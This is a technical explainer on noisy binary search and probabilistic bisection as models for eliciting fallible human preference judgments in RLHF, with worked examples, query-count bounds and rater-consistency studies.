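# Noisy binary search and active querying as models of eliciting human judgments

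## Asking people questions when their answers can be wrong

Noisy binary search locates an unknown position on an ordered list by asking yes-or-no questions when some of the answers are wrong. Noisy twenty questions allows questions about any group of possibilities, not only "higher or lower". Active learning, a branch of machine learning, applies the same idea to learning a rule. The algorithm chooses which examples someone will label, whereas ordinary training uses whatever labelled examples are available. All three methods use adaptive querying, which means choosing each question based on the answers so far. Theorists call the source of the answers an oracle and each question a query. The oracle may be a blood test or an unreliable piece of software, but in work on AI systems it is usually a person, called a rater, who tries to pick the better of two outputs and is sometimes wrong.

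### Binary search and a single wrong answer

Suppose 1,024 AI-written replies to a medical question are ordered from most cautious to most reckless, and an overseer wants to find the first unacceptable one. Binary search starts by asking the overseer about a reply in the middle, number 512. If it is acceptable, the target is among replies 513 to 1,024; if not, it is among the first 512. Each answer halves the candidates, so ten queries leave one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In general, n positions take log₂ n queries. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, start from this count and ask how many queries are needed when answers are noisy.

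If the true target is reply 300 and the rater mistakenly calls reply 512 acceptable on the first query, the search moves to the upper half and never comes back. The rater answers the next nine queries correctly (replies 768, 640, 576 and so on are all unacceptable), and the search ends at 513, which is 213 places off. No one could detect the mistake from the answers, because a flawless rater would have given the same ten if the target had been 513. Ten yes-or-no answers form 1,024 patterns, and each pattern corresponds to one position, so no pattern is available to indicate a mistake. With a 10% chance of error on each answer, all ten are correct only about 35% of the time.

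### Entropy, posteriors and the Bradley–Terry model

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of q × log₂(1/q) over all possibilities, where q is the probability of each. The entropy of 1,024 equally likely positions is 10 bits, which is why ten perfect answers suffice. Four positions with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have 1.75 bits, less than the 2 bits of four equally likely ones, because a questioner can start with the most likely position.

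The same formula measures how much information an unreliable answer can carry. Let p be the error probability, the chance that an answer is wrong. The uncertainty about whether the answer is right is H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. The answer can therefore carry at most I(p) = 1 − H(p) bits, which is called the capacity. The capacity is 0.53 bits at p = 0.1, 0.19 at p = 0.25 and zero at p = 0.5. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) uses it as the benchmark for every search it analyses.

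In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same 50 pairs of AI responses on each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs when judging helpfulness and on 60% when judging summaries. If both err independently at the same rate p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 0.11 for helpfulness and 0.28 for summaries. A judgment about summaries would then carry at most 0.15 bits, less than a third of what a judgment about helpfulness would carry. These estimates are rough because 50 pairs is a small sample and both annotators were co-authors of the paper, and the conversion from agreement to error rate fails if the two tended to make the same mistakes.

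Bayes' rule determines how much to update on an answer that may be wrong. The posterior probability of each possibility is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of getting that answer if the possibility were true, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example above, the two halves of the list start at 50% each. When a rater with p = 0.1 calls reply 512 acceptable, the upper half rises to 90%. If the rater gives the same answer to the same question again, and the second answer is independent of the first, the upper half rises to 98.8%. A contradictory second answer returns both halves to 50%. Ordinary binary search is fragile only because it multiplies the rejected half by zero, which no later answer can undo. Probabilistic bisection avoids this by asking at the median of the posterior and reweighting the two sides. Dereniowski and colleagues add that a uniform starting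 distribution often works very well even when nobody knows the true one.

So far p has been the same for every question. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) lets it vary. It gives every item a score, and the probability that a rater prefers item A, with score a, to item B, with score b, is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), so only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores differ by 2, the rater prefers the better item 88% of the time, and if they differ by 0.1, 52.5% of the time. The error probability therefore rises towards one half as the margin, here the difference between the scores, shrinks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, and points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore show which of two replies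 is better and by how much, but not whether either is good.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters a prompt with two candidate responses, record which response each rater prefers, and fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model towards responses that score highly, normally with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network supplies the scores. Its loss on one comparison is −log of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.69 if the two responses scored equally, 0.13 if the chosen response scored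 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scored 2 lower, so a wrong label has the strongest effect on training when the reward model was confidently right.

Developers ask people to compare responses because comparing them is easier than writing them. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as a main reason for moving beyond human-written demonstrations. Lambert, in a book of the same title, notes that the preferred response may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

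The judgments are still the expensive part. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from an AI model at less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human example and about $0.01 for a synthetic one. Quick judgments cost less. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models, took ten seconds to five minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70. Skilled judgments are slower. Annotators for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) had to compare pieces of code and give their reasons, and the pilot suggested a pace of six pairs an hour. Labels can also be hard to get, even for buyers with money. Lambert reports that buyers of mathematics and coding labels have to book weeks ahead, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*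 (2026) cites the limited availability of experts as a reason expert labelling is hard to scale. Some tasks are beyond any single expert, which is the starting point of *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025).

Which questions people are asked still matters a good deal when AI produces most of the labels, because a small number of human answers may have to guide or check a large amount of automated labelling. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they trained on both, up to $1,000, but they measured the results with an AI judge and needed human labels to check it. In the Skywork project, human effort covered only a couple of percent of the final training pool but accounted for most of the gains in performance.

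Asking people questions when their answers can be wrong is one half of what researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contains two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 meant making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes the problem as how to reward the right behaviour even where people cannot efficiently judge it. The 2016 definition is about having too few answers, and choosing better questions helps with that directly. In the later two versions, the answers may be no better than a guess, and it is much less obvious how much choosing better questions can help.

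### Thresholds, rankings and scoring rules

People who collect judgments may be after quite different things, and the cost depends heavily on which.

A threshold is the point on an ordered scale where the correct answer changes, such as from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" in the medical example. The order is already known, so the only unknown is the threshold's position, which takes 10 bits to specify for 1,024 replies. Gretta and Price give an example from toxicology, the dose that kills half of a population.

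Ranking 1,024 replies means finding the right order among 1,024 factorial possible ones. The logarithm of that number is about 8,770 bits, so even a perfect rater would have to make roughly 8,770 pairwise comparisons. Theorists treat ranking from noisy comparisons as a separate problem called noisy sorting. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives one lower bound for sorting and another for binary search.

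When the goal is to find a scoring rule, which has to cover outputs that no rater has seen, the search is over candidate rules. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the yes-or-no version, where one of N candidate rules is correct and each query is an example to classify. Nowak's algorithm asks about the example on which the surviving rules split most evenly. At least log₂ N queries are necessary, but an even split may not exist, because rules, unlike positions on a list, have no natural order. Reward models are scoring rules on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest kind, a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. For LLaMA 7B, a small open model, there are 4,096 unknown weights. Because each is a real number, no finite number of yes-or-no answers can determine them exactly, so the aim is a good estimate.

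Even small changes in the goal can change how many queries are needed. Suppose a rater checks n outputs for rule violations with a constant error probability. According to results reviewed in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026), finding out whether any output breaks the rule takes a number of queries proportional to n, while counting the violations takes on the order of n log n.

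### Four premises

The guarantees in this field depend on a model of how answers go wrong. Nowak's model has four premises: a correct rule exists, the rule does not change, each answer is more likely right than wrong, and a repeated question gets a fresh, independent answer. Seventeen years later, Gu and colleagues use nearly the same model, with one constant error probability below one half.

1. Repeated answers err independently. Given the truth, a mistake on the first asking makes a mistake on the second neither more nor less likely. For a rater this would mean that someone who misjudges a pair on Monday has, on Friday, the same chance of judging it correctly as if Monday had never happened. Repetition then buys accuracy: with p = 0.1, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. When several raters answer, the premise also requires that one person's mistake be no guide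 to another's.

2. Every question has an error probability below one half. Nowak takes the largest error probability over all possible queries and requires that even this stay under one half. For a rater it would mean that no pair exists, however technical or however persuasive the worse answer, on which the rater more often than not picks the wrong one. An average error rate of 10% does not establish this. On a question with p = 0.6, the majority of five answers is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. An oracle known to be wrong 60% of the time would do no harm, since one could reverse its answers. The trouble comes when nobody knows which questions are the bad ones.

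3. The target stays fixed. In the formulation of Dereniowski and colleagues, someone chooses the target before the first query and it does not move. A rater would have to apply the same standard to the thousandth comparison as to the first. Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts people's preferences. Where several raters contribute, they would also need a common standard, and Liu and colleagues observe that the usual Bradley–Terry model assumes exactly this: all annotators share one underlying preference.

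4. Errors do not depend on how the questions are selected. The chance of a wrong answer may vary from query to query, but it must not depend on the earlier answers or on the reason for asking. A rater would be as accurate on a pair that an algorithm picked for being informative as on the identical pair drawn at random. An error rate measured on randomly drawn pairs would also have to hold for the mixture of pairs that the algorithm ends up asking about. This premise seldom gets a line of its own, since the word "independently" covers most of it, and it is easy to mishandle even in pure mathematics. Dereniowski and colleagues found a flaw of this sort in a well-known 2008 proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim. The answers there were independent, but the positions of the queries depended on earlier answers, so the proof could not pick out the queries on one side of the target and treat their errors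 as a run of independent coin flips.

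## Searching when every answer has the same chance of error

In the simplest model of a fallible rater, every question has the same error probability p, below one half, and mistakes are independent. Real raters are not like this, and Gretta and Price note that in many applications the error probability varies from query to query. The model is still the place to start, because theorists have worked out how many questions a search requires in it, including the constants.

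### Repeating each question

The obvious way to deal with wrong answers is to ask each question several times and go with the majority. Suppose we search the list of 1,024 replies again, using a rater with p = 0.25, which is close to the error rate estimated above for judgments about summaries. Ordinary binary search needs ten correct verdicts, so for the whole search to fail at most 1% of the time, each verdict can be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The majority of 31 answers is wrong 0.13% of the time and the majority of 33 is wrong 0.095% of the time, so the search needs 33 answers to each of ten questions, or 330 in all.

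Some of those answers are unnecessary. If the first 17 agree, the other 16 cannot change the outcome. Gu and Xu, in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a better rule, which they call folklore. It updates the posterior after each answer and stops once one of the two possibilities is probable enough. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by (1 − p)/p, which is 3 here, so this means stopping when one answer leads by a set number of votes. A lead of seven gives odds of 3⁷, or 2,187 to 1. The lead grows by an average of 1 − 2p, or half a vote, per question, so each verdict takes about 14 answers and the whole search about 140.

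Both rules still ask more questions than necessary. They seek near-certainty about reply 512 before moving to another reply, then ignore what later answers reveal about it. Suppose the first unacceptable reply is number 300. A rater who later calls reply 400 unacceptable also provides evidence that reply 512 is unacceptable, because the list is in order. A search that could revise its early conclusions could use that evidence without asking more questions.

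### Probabilistic bisection

Horstein published such a search in 1963 as a solution to a problem in communication. A sender wants to transmit a number between 0 and 1 over a line that flips each bit with probability p, and can see what the receiver gets. Shayevitz and Feder (2009) describe the scheme in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching*. Each bit the sender transmits indicates whether the number lies to the left or right of the median of the receiver's posterior. The same scheme finds a threshold if a questioner takes the place of the receiver and a fallible rater takes the place of the sender and the noisy line.

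Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set it out as a loop:

1. Start with a probability density for the target on the interval from 0 to 1, for example a uniform one.
2. Ask whether the target lies left or right of the density's median.
3. Multiply the density by 2(1 − p) on the side that the answer indicates and by 2p on the other side.
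4. Find the new median and ask again.

The multipliers follow from Bayes' rule. Each side of the median holds half the probability, so the new total is ½ × 2(1 − p) + ½ × 2p = 1, and no rescaling is necessary.

With p = 0.25, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5. The uniform density is 1 everywhere, so the first question is at 0.5. If the answer is "right", the density becomes 0.5 on the left half and 1.5 on the right half. The left half now holds 0.25 of the probability, so another 0.25 must lie between 0.5 and the new median. At a density of 1.5, that distance is 0.25/1.5 = 0.167, so the median moves to 0.667, where the second question is asked. If the answer there is "left", the density becomes 0.75 below 0.5, 2.25 between 0.5 and 0.667, and 0.75 above 0.667. The part below 0.5 holds 0.375 of the probability. The remaining 0.125 needed to reach one half covers a distance of 0.125/2.25 = 0.056,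 so the third question is at 0.556.

The earlier example, with the target at reply 300 and a wrong first answer about reply 512, shows why this helps. Probabilistic bisection with p = 0.25 would next ask about reply 683, then 569, then 455. If the rater correctly rejects all three, the fifth question is about reply 303. The search has then recovered from the first mistake without asking about reply 512 again. Landing so close to the target is luck, and the search is far from finished, since a quarter of the probability still lies above reply 455 and the rest is spread evenly below it.

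In most searches, the median moves back and forth more. *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding*, by Waeber, Frazier and Henderson, shows a run in which the multipliers correspond to an error probability of p = 0.35. The median started at 0.5 and was 0.70 after two answers, 0.20 after twenty and 0.36 after thirty. It was 0.369 after 50 answers, 0.375 after 100 and 0.373 after 150. At that error probability, an answer carries at most 0.066 bits, so 150 answers carry at most about as much information as ten perfect ones.

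### Deriving the cost

The density at any given position is hard to follow, because it depends on where all the questions fell. Waeber and colleagues point out one exception, the density at the target itself. A correct answer always indicates the side the target is on, wherever the question was. So each answer multiplies the density at the target by 2(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and by 2p with probability p. On average its logarithm grows per answer by

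(1 − p) log₂ 2(1 − p) + p log₂ 2p = 1 − H(p) = I(p).

The average gain per question is thus exactly the capacity, I(p). The density starts at 1. Singling out one of n positions requires nearly all the probability to lie in an interval of width 1/n, where the density must be about n. The logarithm of the density there must therefore rise from 0 to about log₂ n, gaining I(p) per question on average, which takes about log₂(n)/I(p) questions. For 1,024 positions and p = 0.25, that is 10/0.1887, or about 53 questions.

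The same formula gives about 19 questions at p = 0.1, 344 at p = 0.4 and 1,384 at p = 0.45. When p is near one half, the capacity is proportional to the square of p's distance from one half, so a rater whose accuracy is half as far above chance needs four times as many questions. Paying to make a poor rater slightly more accurate can therefore be more cost-effective than paying for more answers.

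Asking at the median maximises the expected information from the next answer. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, proved that choosing every question this way also minimises the expected entropy at the end of a series of questions. Asking slightly away from the median loses little information. At p = 0.25, a question that splits the probability 40 to 60 yields 0.181 bits, compared with 0.189 for an even split.

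Fifty-three questions do not guarantee success, however. On average, about 13 of this rater's 53 answers will be wrong, and with exactly 13 wrong the logarithm of the density at the target reaches 10.4. With 17 wrong it reaches only 4.1, and roughly one search in seven has 17 or more wrong answers. High confidence requires more questions, and most of the theoretical work since 1974 has tried to determine how many more.

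### Upper and lower bounds

Write δ for the probability that the finished search names the wrong position. Burnashev and Zigangirov studied a version of Horstein's method for lists in 1974. In the form in which *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* states their result, the search needs at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / I(p)

questions on average, if every position is equally likely at the start. Computer scientists largely overlooked the paper, probably because it existed only in Russian until recently. Feige and colleagues found a search in 1994 whose cost grows at the right rate in n, but with a larger constant than necessary.

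Ben Or and Hassidim rederived the leading term log₂(n)/I(p) in *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search* (2008), apparently without knowing of the Russian work. They also dealt with two practical difficulties. First, a list, unlike an interval, may have no median to ask about. If one position holds 70% of the probability, every question splits the total unevenly. Their algorithm therefore stops bisecting when one position holds enough of the probability, and starts a new search near it. Second, the search starts from a uniform distribution, which an unlucky or malicious choice of target could exploit. Borrowing a trick from work on quantum search, they joined the list to a mirror copy with all answers reversed, forming a circle, and rotated the circle by a random amount. Every target is then equally likely from the algorithm's point of view, however it was chosen.

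One gap in their proof, noted above, is that the positions of the questions depend on earlier answers. *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, the 2025 version of the paper by Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, gives an example. The rightmost question that the algorithm ever asks must have received the answer "left", because "right" would have sent the next question further to the right. A second gap is in the last step, which, like the derivation in the previous section, divides the total information needed by the average gain per question and calls the result the expected number of questions. The average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages, so this step needs a theorem about sums of random terms with a random stopping time. Dereniowski and colleagues use Wald's identity.

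Their own algorithm gives every position a weight and multiplies the weights after each answer, much as Horstein did. When no question splits the weight evenly, it picks at random between the two that come closest, with probabilities chosen so that the split is even on average. For a uniformly random target, it needs at most (log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3)/I(p) questions on average. They present this as an improvement on Burnashev and Zigangirov's 1974 bound, whose extra term log₂((1 − p)/p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, where the problem should become ordinary binary search. The improvement holds only for raters accurate enough that p is below one ninth. Above that, the extra term is smaller than 3, so the 1974 bound is better for a rater with p = 0.25, for example.

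These bounds are for searches that stop once they reach the required confidence, so the number of questions varies. A buyer who has to fix the number in advance needs more questions, to allow for unlucky runs like the one with 17 wrong answers. In Dereniowski and colleagues' bound for that case, the additional questions include a term that grows with √(log n × log(1/δ)).

How close is all this to the best possible? Gu and Xu answered that for searches of variable length, in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. They proved a lower bound and found an algorithm that matches it, both with the leading terms

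(1 − δ) log₂(n) / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The first term is the cost of finding the target. The factor 1 − δ is there because a search that may fail with probability δ could simply give up that often before the first question. The second term is the cost of being sure. One half of it is what the stopping rule described earlier needs to settle a single comparison with error probability δ, and the factor 2 makes sense because a position on a list has two neighbours. The searcher has to confirm that the target is not one place further left and also that it is not one place further right. (Dereniowski and colleagues quote the formula without the factor 2.)

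For 1,024 positions and p = 0.25, the formulas give these numbers of questions:

| Method or bound | Failure at most 1% | Failure at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fixed number of repeats | 330 | 630 |
| Repeats until one answer leads by enough | 140 | 220 |
| Dereniowski and colleagues, upper bound | 104 | 139 |
| Burnashev and Zigangirov, upper bound | 97 | 132 |
| *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, leading terms | 69 | 87 |

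All rows except the first are averages. The last row leaves out a correction that vanishes only for very long lists, so 69 indicates what is achievable but is not guaranteed for a list of this size. Majority voting needs more than three times as many answers as the searches with firm guarantees. The gap widens as the buyer asks for more confidence, because majority voting needs extra answers for each of the ten questions, while the log₂(1/δ) term enters only once in the other searches.

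### How fast the median approaches the target

The bounds above are for lists, and for algorithms that theorists adjusted to make the proofs work. Horstein's original procedure, which searches a continuous interval, was harder to analyse. In a 2008 survey quoted by Waeber and colleagues, Castro and Nowak wrote that it seemed to work extremely well in practice but had few theoretical guarantees, especially about its speed.

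A year later, Shayevitz and Feder gave the first full answer by proving that Horstein's scheme attains capacity. Others had conjectured this for decades but had confirmed it only for isolated values of p. In search terms, their result applies to a target chosen uniformly at random. For any rate R below I(p), the searcher can name an interval of width 2^(−mR) after m questions, and the probability that the interval misses the target goes to zero as m grows. At p = 0.25, the interval's width can therefore halve about every 5.3 questions. *Construction and Analysis of Posterior Matching in Arbitrary Dimensions via Optimal Transport* (2019) also credits them with the first rigorous proof.

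In 2013, Waeber, Frazier and Henderson proved that if p is constant and known and every question is at the median, the expected distance between the median and the target after m questions is at most a constant times e^(−rm), for some r greater than zero. Because this bounds the average error, it limits how much rare searches with very large errors can contribute, which a statement about probabilities alone does not do. The result shows only that some positive r exists, whereas Shayevitz and Feder identified the exact rate. According to *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017), Waeber and colleagues also treated the target as random. In 2016 the same three authors proved exponential convergence for a fixed target, with probability one, if the answers are more accurate than the update rule assumes.

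*Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence*, from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, states in its abstract that the convergence rate "remains unclear" and that the paper resolves a long-standing question. This is odd, because Frazier and colleagues had written ten years earlier that the medians "are now known to converge to the true root at an exponential rate", citing the 2013 proof. The geometric rate announced in 2026 is the same kind of rate. The method does seem to be new. It follows the positions of the questions directly and shows that they oscillate around the target while drawing closer to it, whereas earlier proofs worked with the density or with intervals. The abstract also describes the rate as optimal because it matches binary search with perfect answers. That can only mean that both errors shrink geometrically, not that they shrink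 equally fast, since a perfect answer is worth one bit and an answer with p = 0.25 is worth at most 0.19.

Exponential convergence when p is constant and known was proved by 2013 at the latest, so the disagreement over who proved it first doesn't matter to someone planning to collect judgments.

### When the assumed error probability is wrong

Every method so far except plain majority voting needs a value for p, and nobody knows a rater's p exactly. The effect of a bad guess is easiest to see with the rule that stops at a lead. Suppose the true value of p is 0.25 and the questioner wants each of the ten verdicts to be 99.9% certain.

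- With the correct value, the questioner waits for a lead of seven. The search takes about 140 questions and fails about 0.5% of the time.
- A questioner who believes that p is 0.1 thinks each answer multiplies the odds by nine and stops at a lead of four. The search takes only about 78 questions, and it fails 11.5% of the time.
- A questioner who believes that p is 0.4 waits for a lead of 18. The result is extremely reliable and costs about 360 questions.

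Assuming too high an error rate slows the search, while assuming too low a rate makes the questioner overconfident. The questioner can't detect this overconfidence from the search itself, which finishes early with a failure rate, as computed from the posterior, well below 1%.

In probabilistic bisection, too low a value can do worse damage. Let a be the assumed error probability and p the true one. The multipliers are now 2(1 − a) and 2a, but correct answers still arrive with probability 1 − p, so the logarithm of the density at the target grows on average by

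(1 − p) log₂ 2(1 − a) + p log₂ 2a

per question. This is largest when a equals p. Shayevitz and Feder treat the general problem, a scheme designed for the wrong channel, and derive the rates it can still achieve. For a true p of 0.25 the growth is 0.189 bits with the correct value and 0.117 bits with a = 0.4, so the leading cost for 1,024 positions rises from 53 questions to about 86. With a = 0.1 the growth is 0.056 bits and the cost about 180. An overconfident update rule is slow too, because each wrong answer pushes the density at the target down so far that several correct ones have to repair it. If a is below about 0.08, the growth is negative. The density at the true position then tends to zero, and further answers from the same rater, who is right three times out of four, make the truth look ever less likely.

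The growth stays positive, however, for every assumed value between the true p and one half. This fits the 2016 theorem of Frazier and colleagues, who deliberately update with a lower accuracy than the answers have and still obtain exponential convergence. Understating the rater's accuracy also keeps the confidence interval valid. Waeber and colleagues construct an interval from the positions whose density has not fallen too far behind the growth expected at the target. After any given number of questions, this interval contains the target with at least the stated probability, provided the answers are at least as accurate as assumed.

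When the error probability is uncertain, it is therefore safer to guess high. The probabilistic bisection function listed on RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, assumes by default that answers are right with probability 0.6, which means an error probability of 0.4. For a rater with p = 0.25, this default requires about 60% more questions than the correct value would.

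The alternative is to estimate p during the search. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* does this by asking each question several times and using the answers to estimate how reliable the oracle is at that point. The estimate depends on the repeats being independent. If a rater makes the same mistake every time, the answers are unanimous and the estimated error probability is near zero. Underestimating p in this way does more harm than overestimating it.

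## Errors that become more common near the threshold

A rater who rejects a dangerous reply at once may hesitate over one that is only slightly too casual about side effects. With a constant p, the two questions would be equally hard, which is a poor description of people. This inaccuracy matters a lot for a search, because after a few steps of bisection most questions are close calls.

Frazier and colleagues give a general reason why errors become more common near the threshold. Suppose each judgment is a true value plus random noise, and the rater reports only whether the sum is positive. If the true value passes smoothly through zero at the threshold while the noise stays equally large, the noise determines more of the answers as the threshold gets closer, and the error probability rises to one half.

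Suppose that in the list of 1,024 medical replies, a rater's error probability d places from the threshold is 1/(1 + exp(d/100)). This is the Bradley–Terry curve for a score that changes by 1 every 100 places. The rater errs 12% of the time at 200 places, 27% at 100 places, 47.5% at 10 places and 49.75% at one place.

Probabilistic bisection with a fixed p = 0.25 fails with such a rater. By the growth formula in the previous section, the density at the target shrinks on average whenever the true error probability exceeds 0.37. Here it does so for every question within 54 places of the threshold, so the updates become misleading as the search gets close. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* describes the same failure in a naive version that asks questions too close to the threshold and whose posterior never collapses onto it.

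### How agreement depends on the margin

Few studies have directly measured this effect in people who judge AI outputs, and most are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" (34 of 46 pairs), compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29).

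If errors are independent, these figures correspond to p of about 0.15 and 0.29. Both estimates are rough. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some failures to repeat a preference may have been ties rather than reversals, which would make the estimates too high. A mistake made on both occasions counts as agreement, which makes them too low. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in six even if the 75 judgments, which came from ten people, were independent. The team kept only the clear preferences, 291 pairs, for its reward model, so the model's 72.8% accuracy applies to the easier comparisons.

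A much larger sample shows the same pattern. HelpSteer3 is a public collection of human comparisons in which raters score each preference from 1 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one rater at a time and kept only the cases where the pair's other raters all preferred the same response. The held-out rater agreed with them in 96.35% of 3,236 cases where their preference was weak, and in all 3,929 cases where it was stronger. These figures don't measure agreement in general, because they exclude cases where the other raters disagreed. The perfect agreement in the stronger cases may also be an artifact of filtering, since it would follow automatically if someone had removed all pairs whose scores were more than two points apart before releasing the data.

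Both studies measure the margin by how strongly the raters said they felt. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on AI caregivers for people with dementia, uses a separate measure, the difference between the scores an AI judge gave the two responses. Three people judged each of 400 pairs. The rank correlation between the score difference and the direction of their votes was 0.66, so larger differences generally went with clearer votes.

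A rater who seems to make an error on a close pair may have judged it a tie but had no way to report one. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare ties. They gave identical verdicts in 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts in 10%, so most mismatches were between a preference and a tie. A forced choice would have turned many of those ties into something like coin flips.

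The consistency of AI judges also varies from question to question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on average when asked again, but they never changed on many questions and changed nearly half the time on others.

An error probability near one half can also mean that the rater has no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable judgments, but argue that people often answer ambiguous or value-laden questions without holding a view. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. More answers help to find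 the threshold when a rater has a standard by which two replies are nearly equal, but without a standard there is no threshold to find, and more answers only measure the even split more precisely.

### Repeating a question until the answers settle it

Frazier and colleagues keep the bisection but replace each single answer with a verdict based on many. The questioner asks the same question repeatedly and keeps a tally, adding one for "right" and subtracting one for "left". After m answers, the questioner stops if the tally has reached

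√(2m(ln(m + 1) + ln(1/γ)))

in either direction, takes that direction as the verdict, updates the density and moves to the new median. The questioner chooses γ beforehand, and each verdict is wrong with probability at most γ/2.

With γ = 0.02, a verdict is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the earliest possible verdict comes after 14 unanimous answers. A verdict requires a split of at least 71 to 29 after 100 answers, 574 to 426 after 1,000, and 5,257 to 4,743 after 10,000.

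Statisticians call this a test of power one because it is certain to stop eventually if p is below one half. If p is exactly one half, the chance that it ever stops is at most γ. The required lead has to grow to maintain this bound, because fair coin flips would eventually reach any fixed lead. Unlike the fixed lead in the previous section, this test doesn't require a value for p.

By the 2016 theorem mentioned above, the distance from the median to the threshold now shrinks exponentially in the number of points tried. But a buyer pays for answers, and the number of answers per point grows quickly. For the logistic rater, one verdict that is wrong at most 1% of the time takes roughly this many:

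| Distance from threshold | Error probability | Answers if the questioner knows p | Answers with the power-one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 places | 0.12 | 4 | 25 |
| 100 places | 0.27 | 11 | 80 |
| 50 places | 0.38 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 places | 0.475 | 900 | 10,500 |
| 1 place | 0.4975 | 90,000 | 1.4 million |

The third column uses the fixed-lead rule, and the last shows where the average tally meets the boundary. Few projects could collect 10,500 independent judgments of one reply. If a question falls exactly on the threshold, the test may never end. Frazier and colleagues remark that this could even be desirable in practice, since the search has found its target. But no one can tell whether a test will never end or is just slow.

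### Where the square root comes from

If g is the gap between p and one half, then after m answers the correct side leads by 2gm on average, while chance moves the tally by about √m. The lead can be reliably distinguished from chance once 2gm is several times √m, which takes a number of answers proportional to 1/g². At a small distance d from the threshold, the logistic curve is nearly straight and g is about d/400, so halving the distance halves the gap and quadruples the number of answers needed.

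If each point tried is half as far from the threshold as the one before, the number of answers needed quadruples from each point to the next, and the last point takes about three quarters of the total. After k points, the distance has shrunk by a factor of 2^k, and the total number of answers T has grown in proportion to 4^k, the square of that factor. The error is therefore proportional to T^(−1/2). Halving it takes four times as many answers, and gaining a decimal place takes a hundred times as many. If p were constant, every point would need the same number of answers, and the error would shrink exponentially in T.

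The power-one test needs slightly more answers than this. Frazier and colleagues prove that the medians fall just short of the T^(−1/2) rate if the gap shrinks at least in proportion to the distance. They also study a weighted average of all the points tried, which favours points that took many answers. They prove that this average achieves a rate of T^(−r) for any r below one half if the gap grows at least in proportion to the distance, as it does near the threshold of a logistic curve. They conjecture that the error of bisection itself is of order T^(−1/2) ln T.

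Frazier and colleagues compare bisection with stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951. Stochastic approximation uses no posterior. After the nth response, it moves the current estimate by α/n times the response, where α is a constant that the user chooses. If α is well chosen, the error shrinks as T^(−1/2), where T is the number of responses. According to Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, the rate drops to T^(−αb) if αb is less than one half, where b is the slope of the response curve at the threshold. If αb is 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many responses. Frazier and colleagues still see value in bisection, partly because it avoids this kind of tuning and partly because its posterior density shows how uncertain the result is.

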